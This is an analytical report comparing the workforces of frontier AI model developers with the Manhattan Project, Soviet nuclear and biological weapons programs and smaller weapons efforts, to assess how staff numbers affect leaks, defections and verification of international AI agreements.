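# How many people frontier AI programs need, compared with the Manhattan Project and Soviet weapons programs, and what that means for leaks and defections

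## What is being compared, and why the number of people matters

The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, employed about 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4, the language model the company released in March 2023, lists 287 contributors. The wartime figure includes construction crews and plant operators as well as physicists, while the GPT-4 list includes only people OpenAI credited with work on the model.

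The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, took the wartime number from a once-secret postwar report on the project's personnel. The exact peak was 125,310. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, counted the names in the GPT-4 paper. Their count leaves out Microsoft, which supplied infrastructure for the training. They also caution that such lists probably omit data-center builders and maintenance crews, suppliers' employees and product staff.

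Even after these corrections, an AI program still looks small compared with a wartime weapons program, and its staff are generally better paid and freer to work abroad. The question here is whether these differences make its secrets safer or less safe.

### The programs

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Developers make one through training, a long computation in which software adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) until the output fits a large body of example data. The largest training runs of 2025 probably took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of that expert assessment. Developers then refine the trained model for particular tasks. They increasingly look for improvements in this later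 stage, called post-training, according to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

The work falls roughly into research, engineering, data and operations. Researchers look for better algorithms, usually by trying ideas in small experiments and repeating the promising ones at larger scale. Engineers write the code that lets thousands of chips work on one model. Data staff collect, filter and grade the material the model learns from, and operations staff keep the computing clusters running for months. The work produces a set of files, which a thief can copy without removing the originals.

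The Manhattan Project produced atomic bombs, which are much harder to carry away than an AI model. The US Army ran the project from 1942, with uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State and a design laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico. It cost about $2 billion in 1940s dollars. It went from laboratory research to a delivered weapon in about two and a half years, a pace that Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* calls a major industrial achievement for any large organization.

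Biopreparat, a Soviet agency founded in 1974, developed biological weapons behind a civilian front and employed some 30,000 to 40,000 people. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Biopreparat is therefore a closer precedent for a state that cheats on an arms agreement than the Manhattan Project, which was also secret but broke no treaty.

### Four ways to count a workforce

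Peak employment is the largest number of people on the payroll at one time. Cumulative employment is the number of people who ever worked on the program, and turnover can push it far above the peak. Construction crews at Hanford turned over at an average of 20 percent a month, so managers had to keep hiring to maintain their numbers. Wellerstein reads about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946 from the personnel report, though he allows that some people may appear more than once. He estimates that about half a million people worked on the bomb up to August 1945.

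Technical staff are the scientists, engineers and technicians who design the product or make its central processes work. An informed insider is someone who knows enough about a program's purpose or methods to expose something important. Payrolls don't show who the informed insiders were, so historians have to estimate their number from what managers told people and what those people later remembered.

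Managers can keep that number low by compartmentalization, which means telling each person only what the job requires. The Manhattan Project did this on a very large scale. In Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?*, the historian Alexandra Levy explains that managers deliberately kept the project's purpose from most of the more than 600,000 people involved. Time's *Atomic Age Manhattan District* gives the same impression, that workers heard in general terms that the job was urgent but few knew what was extraordinary about it.

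An example shows how much the four counts can differ. Suppose a state builds a secret research and production complex over five years.

| Count | Who belongs to it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative employment | Everyone who worked there at any time | 50,000 |
| Peak employment | The payroll in the busiest month | 20,000 |
| Technical staff | Scientists, engineers and technicians in that month | 2,500 |
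| Informed insiders | People who could expose something that matters | 500 |

Cumulative employment here is a hundred times the number of informed insiders. An accountant, a security officer or a minister's secretary may understand the program's whole purpose, while some of the 2,500 technical staff know about only one valve or one chemical reaction. The 500 insiders are therefore not simply the top fifth of the technical staff.

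Consider an AI program, also hypothetical, with 300 technical staff, 250 of whom know what they are building and how. The weapons complex employed about 170 times as many people in total, but had only twice as many informed insiders. An argument about leaks that starts from the ratio of 170 is therefore mistaken, even before considering loyalty or pay.

Uninformed workers can still reveal that a program exists, though very little about how it works. A carpenter who knows no physics can tell a neighbor that the government is building something enormous behind a fence, and by early 1943 American newspapers were already reporting large construction in Tennessee and Washington State.

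### Exposure and loss of contents

In this report, "exposure" means that outsiders learn that a program exists or what it is for. "Loss of contents" means that a rival obtains technical knowledge, designs or model files, whether or not the public hears of it.

Outsiders can discover that a secret program exists without learning its contents, and even without help from a disloyal insider. In April 1942 Georgii Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, wrote to Stalin to warn him of an atomic bomb. According to the US Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, he had noticed a sudden drop in British and American publications on nuclear fission. He could tell from this that something was going on, but not how to build a bomb.

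Insiders can cause exposure, loss of contents or both, and they do so in several ways:

- A leak is any unauthorised disclosure by an insider, deliberate or careless. It covers a stolen blueprint and also an indiscreet remark at dinner.
- Whistleblowing is deliberate disclosure in order to report wrongdoing or danger. A whistleblower usually aims at exposure and may reveal no technical detail at all.
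- Espionage is the secret passing of information to another state, normally by someone who stays in the job and goes on collecting.
- Defection means that an insider leaves for a rival state and takes knowledge along. The Soviet biologist Vladimir Pasechnik did this in 1989, when he left for Britain and described Biopreparat to Western intelligence.
- A job move is a change of employer between companies. It is usually legal and public, and what the employee remembers goes along too.

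Hackers can also take files with no insider's help, and the size of the staff says little about that danger.

Exposure and loss of contents differ most in espionage, because one spy reporting to one government can give away all of a program's secrets without the rest of the world finding out. A government with a spy inside a rival's program has good reason to stay quiet. Publishing what it knew would point investigators toward its source, cut off the supply of documents and give the rival a chance to change its plans. The rival often does not know what it has lost.

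Soviet intelligence first heard in September 1941 that Britain and the United States were discussing an atomic bomb, almost a year before the Army created the Manhattan Project's organization. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, later gave the Soviets detailed information about weapon design. He confessed only in January 1950, months after the Soviet Union had tested a device that Department of Energy historians call virtually identical to the first American one. Germany and Japan, the countries the Army had most wanted to keep the secret from, picked up rumors but never got a spy inside the project.

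At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, President Truman mentioned to Stalin, as if in passing, that the United States had a new and unusually destructive weapon. Stalin hardly reacted. The Department of Energy's *Potsdam and the Final Decision to Use the Bomb* attributes his calm to almost four years of intelligence reports. Truman, who had become president only that April, boasted in a note that Stalin had not understood the hint, but Stalin had known of the project three years before Truman did, according to the Department of Energy's *Potsdam Note*.

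A program can be exposed to some people and remain secret from others. Moscow knew about the Manhattan Project and had much of its secret information, while Berlin, Tokyo and the American public did not. This is why "the best-kept secret of the war" and "a thoroughly penetrated program" are both fair descriptions.

### Why states would want to know

The number of people matters most for detecting cheating on an agreement between states to limit AI development, a problem that has not yet arisen in practice. Each state would want to know whether another was cheating, because a state that held back alone could fall behind. Baker and colleagues argue that states may refuse such limits unless they can check on one another. States would fear a covert program, meaning one whose existence is hidden from outsiders, and not only its technical details.

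In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) judges AI research harder to detect than the secret weapons programs of the past, because chips and data centers are its only inputs that leave a notable physical footprint. Much of the research needs little of either. He cites Barnett's estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, a standard Nvidia data-center chip, to develop. But testing ideas at full scale takes far more computing power and is easier to notice.

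Even large sites might escape notice, however. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), concealing 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but inspectors could not rule it out with full confidence. In the same analysis, on the order of a million of the 20.2 million chips produced could not be traced to an owner.

People are one of the remaining traces. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that hundreds to thousands of experts have the skills to contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip fabrication. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable overall figure for AI researchers of concern. His range runs from thousands, for technical staff at frontier companies, to tens of millions, if one includes every software engineer. The range is wide because, as with the four counts, the answer depends on who one thinks could make a difference.

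This is the reason for proposals that rely on staff, such as interviews, intelligence work and whistleblower programs. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) uses "whistleblower program" to mean a central, industry-wide office that receives and investigates tips and offers whistleblowers payment or protection. For checking an agreement, violations must be exposed to the other parties, but not necessarily to the public. A spy's report may convince the government that receives it, but Baker and colleagues point out that third parties have trouble verifying intelligence findings. A whistleblower who can speak openly may therefore persuade more countries than a better-placed spy whose identity must stay secret.

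Each government wants its own AI staff to guard designs and model files from rivals, but wants a rival's staff to talk if the rival cheats. A small workforce could help one of these aims and hurt the other.

### Two intuitions about small groups

A secret seems safer with fewer people. Any insider might be a spy, a whistleblower or careless, and security officers can vet and watch 50 people far more closely than 50,000. The wartime record lends this some support. Most of those who gave atomic secrets to the Soviet Union volunteered for ideological reasons, and in most cases did not know that anyone else was doing the same. If people volunteer more or less independently, a larger informed staff will contain more volunteers. Baker and colleagues recognize that this implies a weakness in verification, because a violator might involve only a small group of well-vetted and closely watched people.

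The rival intuition is that each member of a small group poses a greater risk. When a few hundred people do the work, each tends to know more of it, and compartmentalization is harder to maintain without slowing everyone down. People with rare skills can leave more easily, because other employers and other countries want them. Colleagues may also notice when a well-known researcher stops publishing, resigns without explanation or moves to a remote site, much as Flerov noticed the missing papers. Rare skills also shorten the list of people a foreign intelligence service would have to follow.

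The expected number of disclosures in a year is roughly the number of informed insiders multiplied by the leak rate, which is the chance that any one of them discloses the secret that year. People who trust small groups assume the leak rate stays about the same as the group shrinks, while people who distrust them expect it to rise. In the invented example, the AI program had 250 informed insiders and the weapons complex had 500, so the AI program would have fewer expected disclosures only if its leak rate were less than twice the complex's. This calculation counts all disclosures equally, but one researcher who knows the whole method can do more damage than a dozen who each know a fragment.

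The number of insiders may also keep falling. Baker and colleagues note that AI systems could take over much of the engineering and research, leaving fewer people who could be interviewed or blow the whistle. They expect that some leaders, data-center workers and human overseers could remain.

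## How many people the Manhattan Project and Soviet weapons programs employed

About two thirds of the Manhattan Project's employees at its peak in June 1944 were construction workers. Vincent Jones's official Army history, *Manhattan* (1985), puts the total for that month at about 129,000, including 84,500 construction workers and 40,500 plant operators. That total is slightly above the personnel report's figure. Research employed far fewer people. On the monthly employment chart that Wellerstein reproduces, Los Alamos and its related sites had a couple of thousand people at most, under 2 percent of the workforce.

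The chart comes from the same personnel report, which the Manhattan District, the Army organization in charge, compiled for its internal history. The report is a good source for hiring and payrolls but a weaker one for Los Alamos, which is covered in a separate volume, according to its foreword. The chart covers contractors' employees, so it may miss soldiers the Army posted to the laboratory. "A couple of thousand" is therefore a rough size for the design laboratory. It is too low for the project's whole technical staff, because physicists in Chicago, Berkeley and New York also worked on the bomb.

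### Turnover and the half-million estimate

Turnover can push the total number of people employed well above the peak workforce. At the 20 percent monthly turnover rate in Hanford construction, a contractor that needed 1,000 workers on a site for a year would have to hire 200 replacements a month, or 2,400 over the year, and would employ 3,400 people in total. At the 6.6 percent monthly rate among Oak Ridge plant operators, filling the same 1,000 jobs would take about 1,800 people.

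At Hanford, three construction workers resigned for every one the contractors fired. According to figures Wellerstein copied from the personnel report, 26 percent of those who resigned cited their own illness, 20 percent working or living conditions, 19 percent a move away, 14 percent another job, 13 percent illness in the family, and only 2 percent wages. About three quarters of those fired had been chronically absent. Robert Bubenzer, a supervisor at the Hanford plant, recalled in a 1986 interview that loneliness and heavy drinking were common behind the barbed wire, where the rules separated even some married couples.

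Wellerstein estimates that the Manhattan Project hired about half a million people before the atomic bombings of Japan, or about one in every 250 Americans. He had no exact count, so he took the monthly employment figures and assumed that contractors replaced 17 percent of the workforce every month. He chose 17 percent because it reproduced the report's total of hires up to the end of 1946. He then removed everyone hired after August 1945, which left about 485,000, and rounded up.

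Assuming a single turnover rate is crude, because rates varied a great deal during the war and turnover in Oak Ridge construction reached about 42 percent in November 1945. The estimate is still probably accurate to within about 100,000 people, which is enough to show that cumulative employment was about four times the peak.

More than 560,000 people had left the Manhattan Project by December 1946, many of them during the war. The Army could not confine that many people, and they took what they had learned home with them. Managers turned away many applicants at Hanford and Oak Ridge, according to Wellerstein, but with this much turnover, employees who had learned very little posed the least risk.

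### What the factories were for

Producing the material for the bomb required most of these people. Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. These two forms, or isotopes, behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so the plants at Oak Ridge had to separate them using their weight difference of about 1 percent.

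One method, gaseous diffusion, turns the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and pumps it against a porous barrier. Lighter molecules move slightly faster, so they get through slightly more often. The molecules have masses of about 349 and 352 atomic mass units, and speed varies with the inverse square root of mass. A single barrier can therefore raise the ratio of light to heavy molecules by a factor of at most √(352/349), or about 1.0043.

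To go from 0.7 percent uranium-235 to 90 percent, the ratio has to rise about 1,250-fold. The number of barriers in sequence is then at least

ln(1,250) / ln(1.0043) ≈ 1,660.

Real barriers perform worse than this ideal. Each stage also needs its own pumps, seals, cooling and instruments, with crews to install them and others to keep them running day and night. The Army did not know which separation method would work in time, so it also built an electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge. Young local women watched the plant's dials and turned its knobs in shifts, and their supervisors did not tell them what the machines were separating.

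Hanford made plutonium, the other possible bomb material. Its reactors converted a little of the uranium-238 in their fuel into plutonium, and workers then dissolved the fuel and extracted the plutonium chemically. The fuel was so radioactive that they had to work by remote control behind thick concrete. Both Hanford and Oak Ridge were remote, so construction crews had to build housing and roads for the workforce in addition to the plants.

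### How many Americans knew the purpose

*Life* magazine guessed in August 1945 that a few dozen men had known the full meaning of the project, and that perhaps a thousand others had known it involved atoms. These figures look low, because Los Alamos alone had up to a couple of thousand people, and its scientists knew they were designing a bomb, although its clerks and machinists may not have. The count would also include scientists at the university laboratories, senior Army officers and the contractors' top managers.

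A range of 1,000 to 5,000 informed insiders is also a guess, but a reasonable one. It is about 1 to 4 percent of peak employment, or at most 1 percent of the half million people who worked on the bomb during the war. The upper end allows for people who worked out the project's purpose for themselves, though we can't count them.

### The Soviet atomic project

The Soviet Union needed the same kinds of factories but had almost no uranium industry to supply them. In April 1945 its uranium mines had 565 workers, including construction crews, and donkeys and sometimes camels carried the ore down from the Pamir Mountains. The first Soviet research reactor alone needed about 50 tons of pure uranium. Soviet teams met that need with about 100 tons of uranium compounds they found in Germany, but a weapons industry would need far more.

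The shortage shows in the best-known estimate of the workforce. David Holloway, in his history *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), reports a CIA estimate from 1950 that between 330,000 and 460,000 people were working on the Soviet project. The estimate breaks down as follows:

| Work | People, about 1950 |
|---|---|
| Mining, in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe | 255,000–361,000 |
| Construction | 50,000–60,000 |
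| Production | 20,000–30,000 |
| Research | 5,000–8,000 |

About 10,000 of the Soviet total were engineers, geologists, scientists or laboratory technicians. More than three quarters of the total worked in mining. Without the miners, the Soviet workforce comes to between 75,000 and 98,000, fewer than the Manhattan Project had at its peak. The Soviet project looks three times as large mainly because its total includes miners, while the American total leaves out the Congolese miners who dug much of the Manhattan Project's uranium for a Belgian company.

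Many of the Soviet workers were prisoners. In early 1945 the NKVD, the Soviet security police, decided to send deported Crimean Tatars to the uranium mines of Central Asia, along with convicts who had useful skills, such as geologists, chemists and mechanics. By August, 2,295 prisoners were working in the new mining combine, according to Medvedev's *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*.

The numbers at Chelyabinsk-40, the main plutonium site in the Urals, were much larger but are much less certain. The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb* quotes CIA documents that report about 60,000 convicts there, along with about 25,000 captured soldiers who had fought for Germany under General Vlasov. But the documents place the soldiers there in 1956, seven years after the first Soviet test, so the figures may not describe the crews who built the plant. Other estimates for the site reach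 at most 40,000 prisoners.

Wellerstein has also seen estimates of about 600,000 for the Soviet bomb, but he names no source, and it is unclear whether the number is a peak or a cumulative total. The distinction may matter less than in the American case, because few Soviet workers could resign. Prisoners from the Gulag, the Soviet labor-camp system, largely built the closed cities, which nobody could enter or leave without permission. Some residents spent their whole lives inside, according to the Nuclear Museum. Workers who could not leave also had few chances to tell outsiders anything, but only a police state could rely on confining tens of thousands of people to protect its secrets.

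### The Soviet biological program

Published totals for the Soviet biological weapons program range from 25,000 to 70,000 people. Much of the difference comes from what each author counted as part of the program. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg 2014) describes four main parts after 1972: facilities in the ministries of defense, agriculture and health, and the nominally civilian agency Biopreparat. Together they had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites.

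Ken Alibek was first deputy director of Biopreparat, part of the Soviet biological weapons program, for four years before he left the program, and he defected to the United States in 1992. In *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*, his statement to a committee of the US Congress, Alibek (1998) said he had been responsible for about 32,000 employees and 40 facilities. He said that Biopreparat had over half of the program's personnel, and that the whole program had over 60,000 people in the late 1980s and early 1990s. If Biopreparat's 32,000 employees were more than half of the total, the program had between 60,000 and about 64,000 people.

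A year later, *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cited Alibek for a total of about 70,000 people. It listed about 40,000 at Biopreparat, of whom about 9,000 were scientists and engineers, about 15,000 at the Ministry of Defense, and about 10,000 at the Ministry of Agriculture. Those three add up to 65,000, which is also cited as the total. Hundreds of scientists in the Academy of Sciences and an unstated number of researchers in other institutions make up the rest.

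*Biological Weapons*, a page from the Federation of American Scientists, gives a much lower range of 25,000 to 32,000 people for the whole program, spread across 20 to 30 military and civilian institutions. The upper end is exactly Alibek's figure for Biopreparat alone. The most likely explanation is that someone mistook the agency's staff for the whole program's, although the page does not show how the range was derived. The same page gives Biopreparat about forty facilities, which is more than the 20 to 30 institutions it gives for the whole program.

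Even within Biopreparat, it is hard to say who was a weapons worker. FAS reports that about half the staff developed weapons and the rest worked on cures and antidotes. The program also had what Soviet planners called mobilization capacity, factories that did other work in peacetime and could switch to weapons production if war seemed near. Counting everyone at these factories gives a far higher total than counting only the people who handled weapons agents.

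At least two of the totals of 60,000, 65,000 and 70,000 go back to Alibek, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. He knew his own agency, Biopreparat, well, but he knew the military side less well. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) explains that all Soviet documents from the time on the offensive program remain classified, and that most of what outsiders know comes from people who worked in Biopreparat. They lacked clearance for high-level decisions and learned some of what they knew about military work from military scientists, partly in casual conversation. The figure of 32,000 is therefore better evidence than any total for the program.

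Biopreparat's scientists seem to have been more likely to know the purpose of their work than the workers at Oak Ridge. When Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed former scientists from the secret laboratories, all of them described compulsory briefings by the KGB, the Soviet security service. The KGB told them that the United States was developing biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. These briefings would have made little sense to scientists who did not know what they were working on. Technicians also learned sensitive information, including details of virulent strains and of the bomblets meant to spread them.

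If all 9,000 of Biopreparat's scientists and engineers knew its purpose, they made up nearly a quarter of its staff. If only half knew, in line with the split between work on weapons and work on cures, the share was about a tenth. So 4,500 to 9,000 people knew, probably more than knew the purpose of the Manhattan Project, although Biopreparat was less than a third of its size. These are rough calculations, and the interviewed scientists may not have been typical. Even with so many insiders, the full scale of the program came out only after senior scientists defected.

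### Smaller programs

South Africa built six nuclear weapons with a few hundred people. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the weapons in March 1993, after the country had dismantled them. According to David Albright's article *South Africa and the Affordable Bomb* (1994), the weapons program employed about 100 people in the early 1980s. About 40 worked directly on weapons, including about 20 who built the devices, and the rest did administration and security. By 1989 the staff had grown to 300, about half of them on weapons work.

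These numbers cover the weapons organization at Armscor, the state arms company, but not the people who enriched the uranium. South Africa's engineers also had the advantage of knowing that a bomb could work, which the Americans of 1942 did not know. They chose the simplest design, which fires one piece of enriched uranium into another, and made a handful of weapons over about a decade. The Americans were racing Germany, so the Manhattan Project built plants for several production methods at once.

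Designing a weapon, without building it, can take even fewer people. In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment, which tested whether a country without nuclear weapons could design one from published information. The laboratory used three young physicists who had recent doctorates, no experience with weapons and no access to secret documents. They chose the harder of the two basic designs, implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium. To test an idea, they described an experiment in writing, and weapons specialists calculated the likely result for them.

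By 1967 the experiment's three participants had a design that the laboratory judged credible, but they never had to make plutonium, build the device or set it off. The experiment is therefore little help in estimating how many people an arsenal takes. It does show that most of the labor is needed for production, since three people could do a version of the design work, while making the material took Hanford and its tens of thousands of construction workers.

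Alibek told Congress that someone with limited training could make a primitive biological weapon in a small space with minimal equipment, although the most effective versions took expertise and a good deal of machinery. The Soviet program was enormous because its leaders wanted large quantities. It stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax formulation and dozens of tons each of smallpox and plague. Leitenberg adds that its seven or eight mobilization plants could together have begun producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order.

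A state with smaller ambitions could have managed with far fewer people. Programs needed large workforces to produce scarce material or large stockpiles, usually in a hurry. A program whose main product is a design doesn't have to produce either.

The table sets out the figures. Shares of people who knew the purpose are the rough estimates explained above.

| Program | Year | Peak | Cumulative | Technical staff | Share who knew the purpose | Quality of the source |
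|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | June 1944 | 125,310 | About 500,000 to August 1945 | A couple of thousand at Los Alamos, more elsewhere | About 1–4% of the peak | Good for payrolls; cumulative figure modeled by Wellerstein |
| Soviet atomic project | About 1950 | 330,000–460,000, mostly miners (one year's estimate) | Unknown; 600,000 in circulation | About 10,000 | Unknown | CIA estimate made from outside |
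| Soviet biological program | Late 1980s | 60,000–70,000 | Unknown | About 9,000 in Biopreparat | About 10–25% of Biopreparat | Largely Alibek; weak for the military side |
| South African nuclear weapons | 1989 | About 300, without uranium enrichment | Unknown | About 150 on weapons work | Unknown | Reconstruction after the program ended |
| Nth Country Experiment | 1964–1967 | 2–3 | 3 | 3 | All | Laboratory's own report; design only |

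## How many people build a frontier AI model

Many AI developers list a model's contributors at the end of the technical paper they release with it, which is the closest they come to publishing a personnel report like the Manhattan District's. Baker and colleagues counted the names on three of these lists. OpenAI's list for GPT-4 has 287 names, including 85 core contributors. Meta's list for Llama 3, a 2024 model, has 529 names, including 222 core contributors. Google DeepMind's list for the first Gemini model has 1,254 names, including 712 core contributors.

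All three models are at least two years old. Google's and OpenAI's contributor lists have since grown, while the best-known Chinese developers each credited fewer than 200 people in 2024 and 2025.

### What the lists count

Comparing the lists requires a single counting rule. The simplest is to count every distinct name a developer credits, whatever the person's job, and exclude outside collaborators. Baker and colleagues did this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary, gives totals for six more recent lists, counted by nearly the same rule.

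Llama 3 is the only model in both sets of counts. Scher and colleagues list 559 names for it, and Baker and colleagues list 529. The extra 30 are probably outside collaborators, whom Baker and colleagues excluded. The 6 percent difference matters little here, because the longest lists have about ten times as many names as the shortest ones from leading developers.

Two more contributor lists extend the range in both directions. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) lists at least 1,700 people, roughly estimated from the length of the list. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2026) credits only 43 people with a South Korean model that the government supported as part of a national AI project. It is doubtful that A.X K2 is a frontier model, but it gives an idea of how small a team can train its own large model.

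| Model | Developer | Year | Names | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2023 | 287 | Baker and colleagues |
| Gemini | Google DeepMind | 2023 | 1,254 | Baker and colleagues |
| Gemini 1.5 | Google DeepMind | 2024 | 1,135 | Scher and colleagues |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 2024 | 529 | Baker and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 2024 | 199 | Scher and colleagues |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 2025 | 177 | Scher and colleagues |
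| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 2025 | 168 | Scher and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 | Google DeepMind | 2025 | At least 1,700 | Estimate from the length of the list |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 2025 | 470 | Scher and colleagues |
| A.X K2 | South Korean national project | 2026 | 43 | Names in Baek and colleagues |

Part of the spread comes from how widely each developer gives credit. *Gemini* (Anil, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023) lists five operations leads, four infrastructure leads and one product lead, alongside the leads for text, vision and training methods. Their teams are probably listed too. A developer that credited only its researchers would have a much shorter list for the same amount of work.

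DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, also credits people who do no research. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) lists research and engineering, data annotation, and business and compliance under separate headings. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) has about 126 names under business and compliance alone, nearly two thirds as many as the entire DeepSeek-V3 list. Either the company has grown a lot since 2024 or it now gives credit more widely.

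When a contributor list groups people by task, those who built the model itself may be a minority. Of the 43 people behind A.X K2, 18 worked on the model, 20 on data, 2 on the computing cluster and 3 on business and compliance. Other lists don't group people by task. *Beam Model Technical Report* (Abdulhamid, Abuelsorour and colleagues, 2026) credits the staff of Reflection, a young AI company, in alphabetical order.

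"Core contributor" is even less reliable than "contributor" as a category. Core contributors make up 30 percent of the names listed for GPT-4, 42 percent for Llama 3 and 57 percent for Gemini. Google listed eight times as many core contributors as OpenAI, but it probably did not need eight times as many central people to build a comparable model, so the two companies probably defined the term differently.

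The lists are also closer to a count of everyone who ever worked on a project than to its peak headcount. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses an asterisk to mark people who had left by the time the paper came out. Baek and colleagues mark those who had changed affiliation, 5 of the 43. So even on a small, recently finished project, more than a tenth of the people who knew how the model worked had already moved elsewhere.

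Adding lists from different companies together can also double-count people who changed employers. Ioannis Antonoglou, for example, appears in the first Gemini paper as a co-lead for reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, and is also on Reflection's list for Beam.

### Who is missing from the lists

GPT-4's contributor list leaves out the staff of Microsoft's cloud division, Azure. A cloud company's engineers can see how many chips a customer is using and for how long. In some arrangements, they may also have access to the stored model files, which would allow them to leak the model itself as well as information about the customer's chip use.

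Data labelers write sample answers, grade a model's output and mark errors. Developers often hire them through other firms, and a few names listed under "data annotation" are unlikely to cover everyone who did this work. A labeler knows little about how the model works, but one who grades its answers every day could notice that an unannounced model is unusually capable.

Still more people contribute to DeepSeek's training data. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes how the company encourages its employees and staff at partner organizations to use the latest model in their routine work and volunteer records of what happened. Engineers then turn the failures into training exercises. The partners' staff thus help improve the model, though few of them could explain how the company trains it.

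Construction crews and maintenance workers at data centers know where the chips are, roughly how much power they draw and perhaps who is paying. Product staff know when a model will appear and what it can do. Both groups could expose a covert program, but neither could normally give a rival the method for building the model. The contributor lists therefore greatly undercount the people who could expose a program. They come closer to the number who could leak its contents, although they include some lawyers and leave out some cloud administrators.

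A company's total headcount is a poor measure of how many people build its models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek and Elon Musk's xAI all need accountants, lawyers and office managers, and a new sales department can add hundreds of employees without adding anyone who knows how the next model works. The number of technical staff is more useful, but Scher and colleagues found too little published detail to count them at Anthropic and xAI.

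### The wider pool of experts

Across the AI field as a whole, the number of people who matter depends on the risk in question. Scher and colleagues give five estimates, from the few people they consider critical to everyone with basic technical knowledge.

| Group | Estimate | What it rests on | Count or guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI | Hundreds | Common belief and one expert's remark | Guess |
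| Technical staff at top AI companies | About 5,000 | Six contributor lists, then an allowance for other companies | Part count, part guess |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | About 70,000 | No stated basis | Estimate of unknown quality |
| Employees of AI hardware companies | About 1 million | Company headcounts from 2023 to 2025 | Count, but of whole companies |
| People with basic technical AI knowledge | Millions to tens of millions | Users of AI websites and courses, software developers | Guess |

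The lowest estimate has the weakest support. David Luan, who ran an AI research lab at Amazon, said in a 2025 interview that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the very expensive computing power for a frontier model. He counted only people whose ability he could judge, so he may have left out capable researchers in China or at companies he did not know well. Those 150 would also need colleagues to run their experiments and keep the machines working.

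The figure of 5,000 is better supported. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 names on the contributor lists for GPT-5, Gemini 1.5, Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2, then nearly doubled that total to allow for Anthropic, xAI and other companies with enough talent. Their count may include people twice if they changed companies, and it includes some business staff. But the Gemini 2.5 list alone has at least 565 more names than the Gemini 1.5 list they used. Five thousand was a reasonable rough estimate for 2025 and is probably low now.

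The figure of a million hardware workers comes from adding up the total staff of ten companies, which is 896,000. More than half of them, 471,000, work for Samsung and Huawei, which also make phones and many other products. Scher and colleagues themselves think the core technical staff are a small part of the total, and that there may be only a few thousand crucial hardware researchers.

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants states to halt the development of superintelligent AI. A small pool of experts would make a halt easier to verify, so their affiliation is a reason for some caution about the estimate of "hundreds". The 5,000 figure is less of a concern because anyone can repeat the addition.

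Scher expects that an agreement banning frontier research would cut the total effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative. If the number of people fell in proportion, 50 to 500 of the 5,000 would remain, spread across all illegal projects worldwide. A covert program might then have fewer staff than any developer in the first table except the South Korean one.

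### Comparing like with like

The Manhattan Project's peak of 125,310 people was about 270 times the 470 on GPT-5's list. It is fairer to compare each kind of work separately, because the list covers mostly research and engineering.

Los Alamos had at most a couple of thousand people. The lists from leading AI developers run from 168 to at least 1,700 names, so the laboratory was about 1 to 12 times as large as the team behind one model. Including the wartime physicists in Chicago, Berkeley and New York would perhaps double or triple these ratios, but they would still be far below 270 to 1.

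If a government merged the leading AI companies into one project, that project might have as many people as Soviet atomic research did in 1950. The companies have 5,000 technical staff, and the CIA estimated that the Soviet research employed 5,000 to 8,000 people.

Production takes more arithmetic. The AI counterpart of the 40,500 plant operators at Oak Ridge and Hanford is the workforce that makes the chips. Five of the companies on Scher and colleagues' list do much of this work:

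- Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, had 36,000 employees in 2025.
- TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures nearly all of them, had 84,000 in 2025.
- ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, had 44,000 in 2024.
- SK Hynix, which makes the fast memory that AI chips need, had 47,000 in 2024.
- Micron, another memory maker, had 43,000 in 2023.

Together they employ about 254,000 people, twice the Manhattan Project's peak workforce. But these companies serve the whole world, so only a share of their employees counts toward any one AI program. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100 chips in 2024. A program that bought 100,000 of them would take 5 to 7 percent of that year's shipments. That share of the 254,000 employees is about 13,000 to 17,000 people working for a year.

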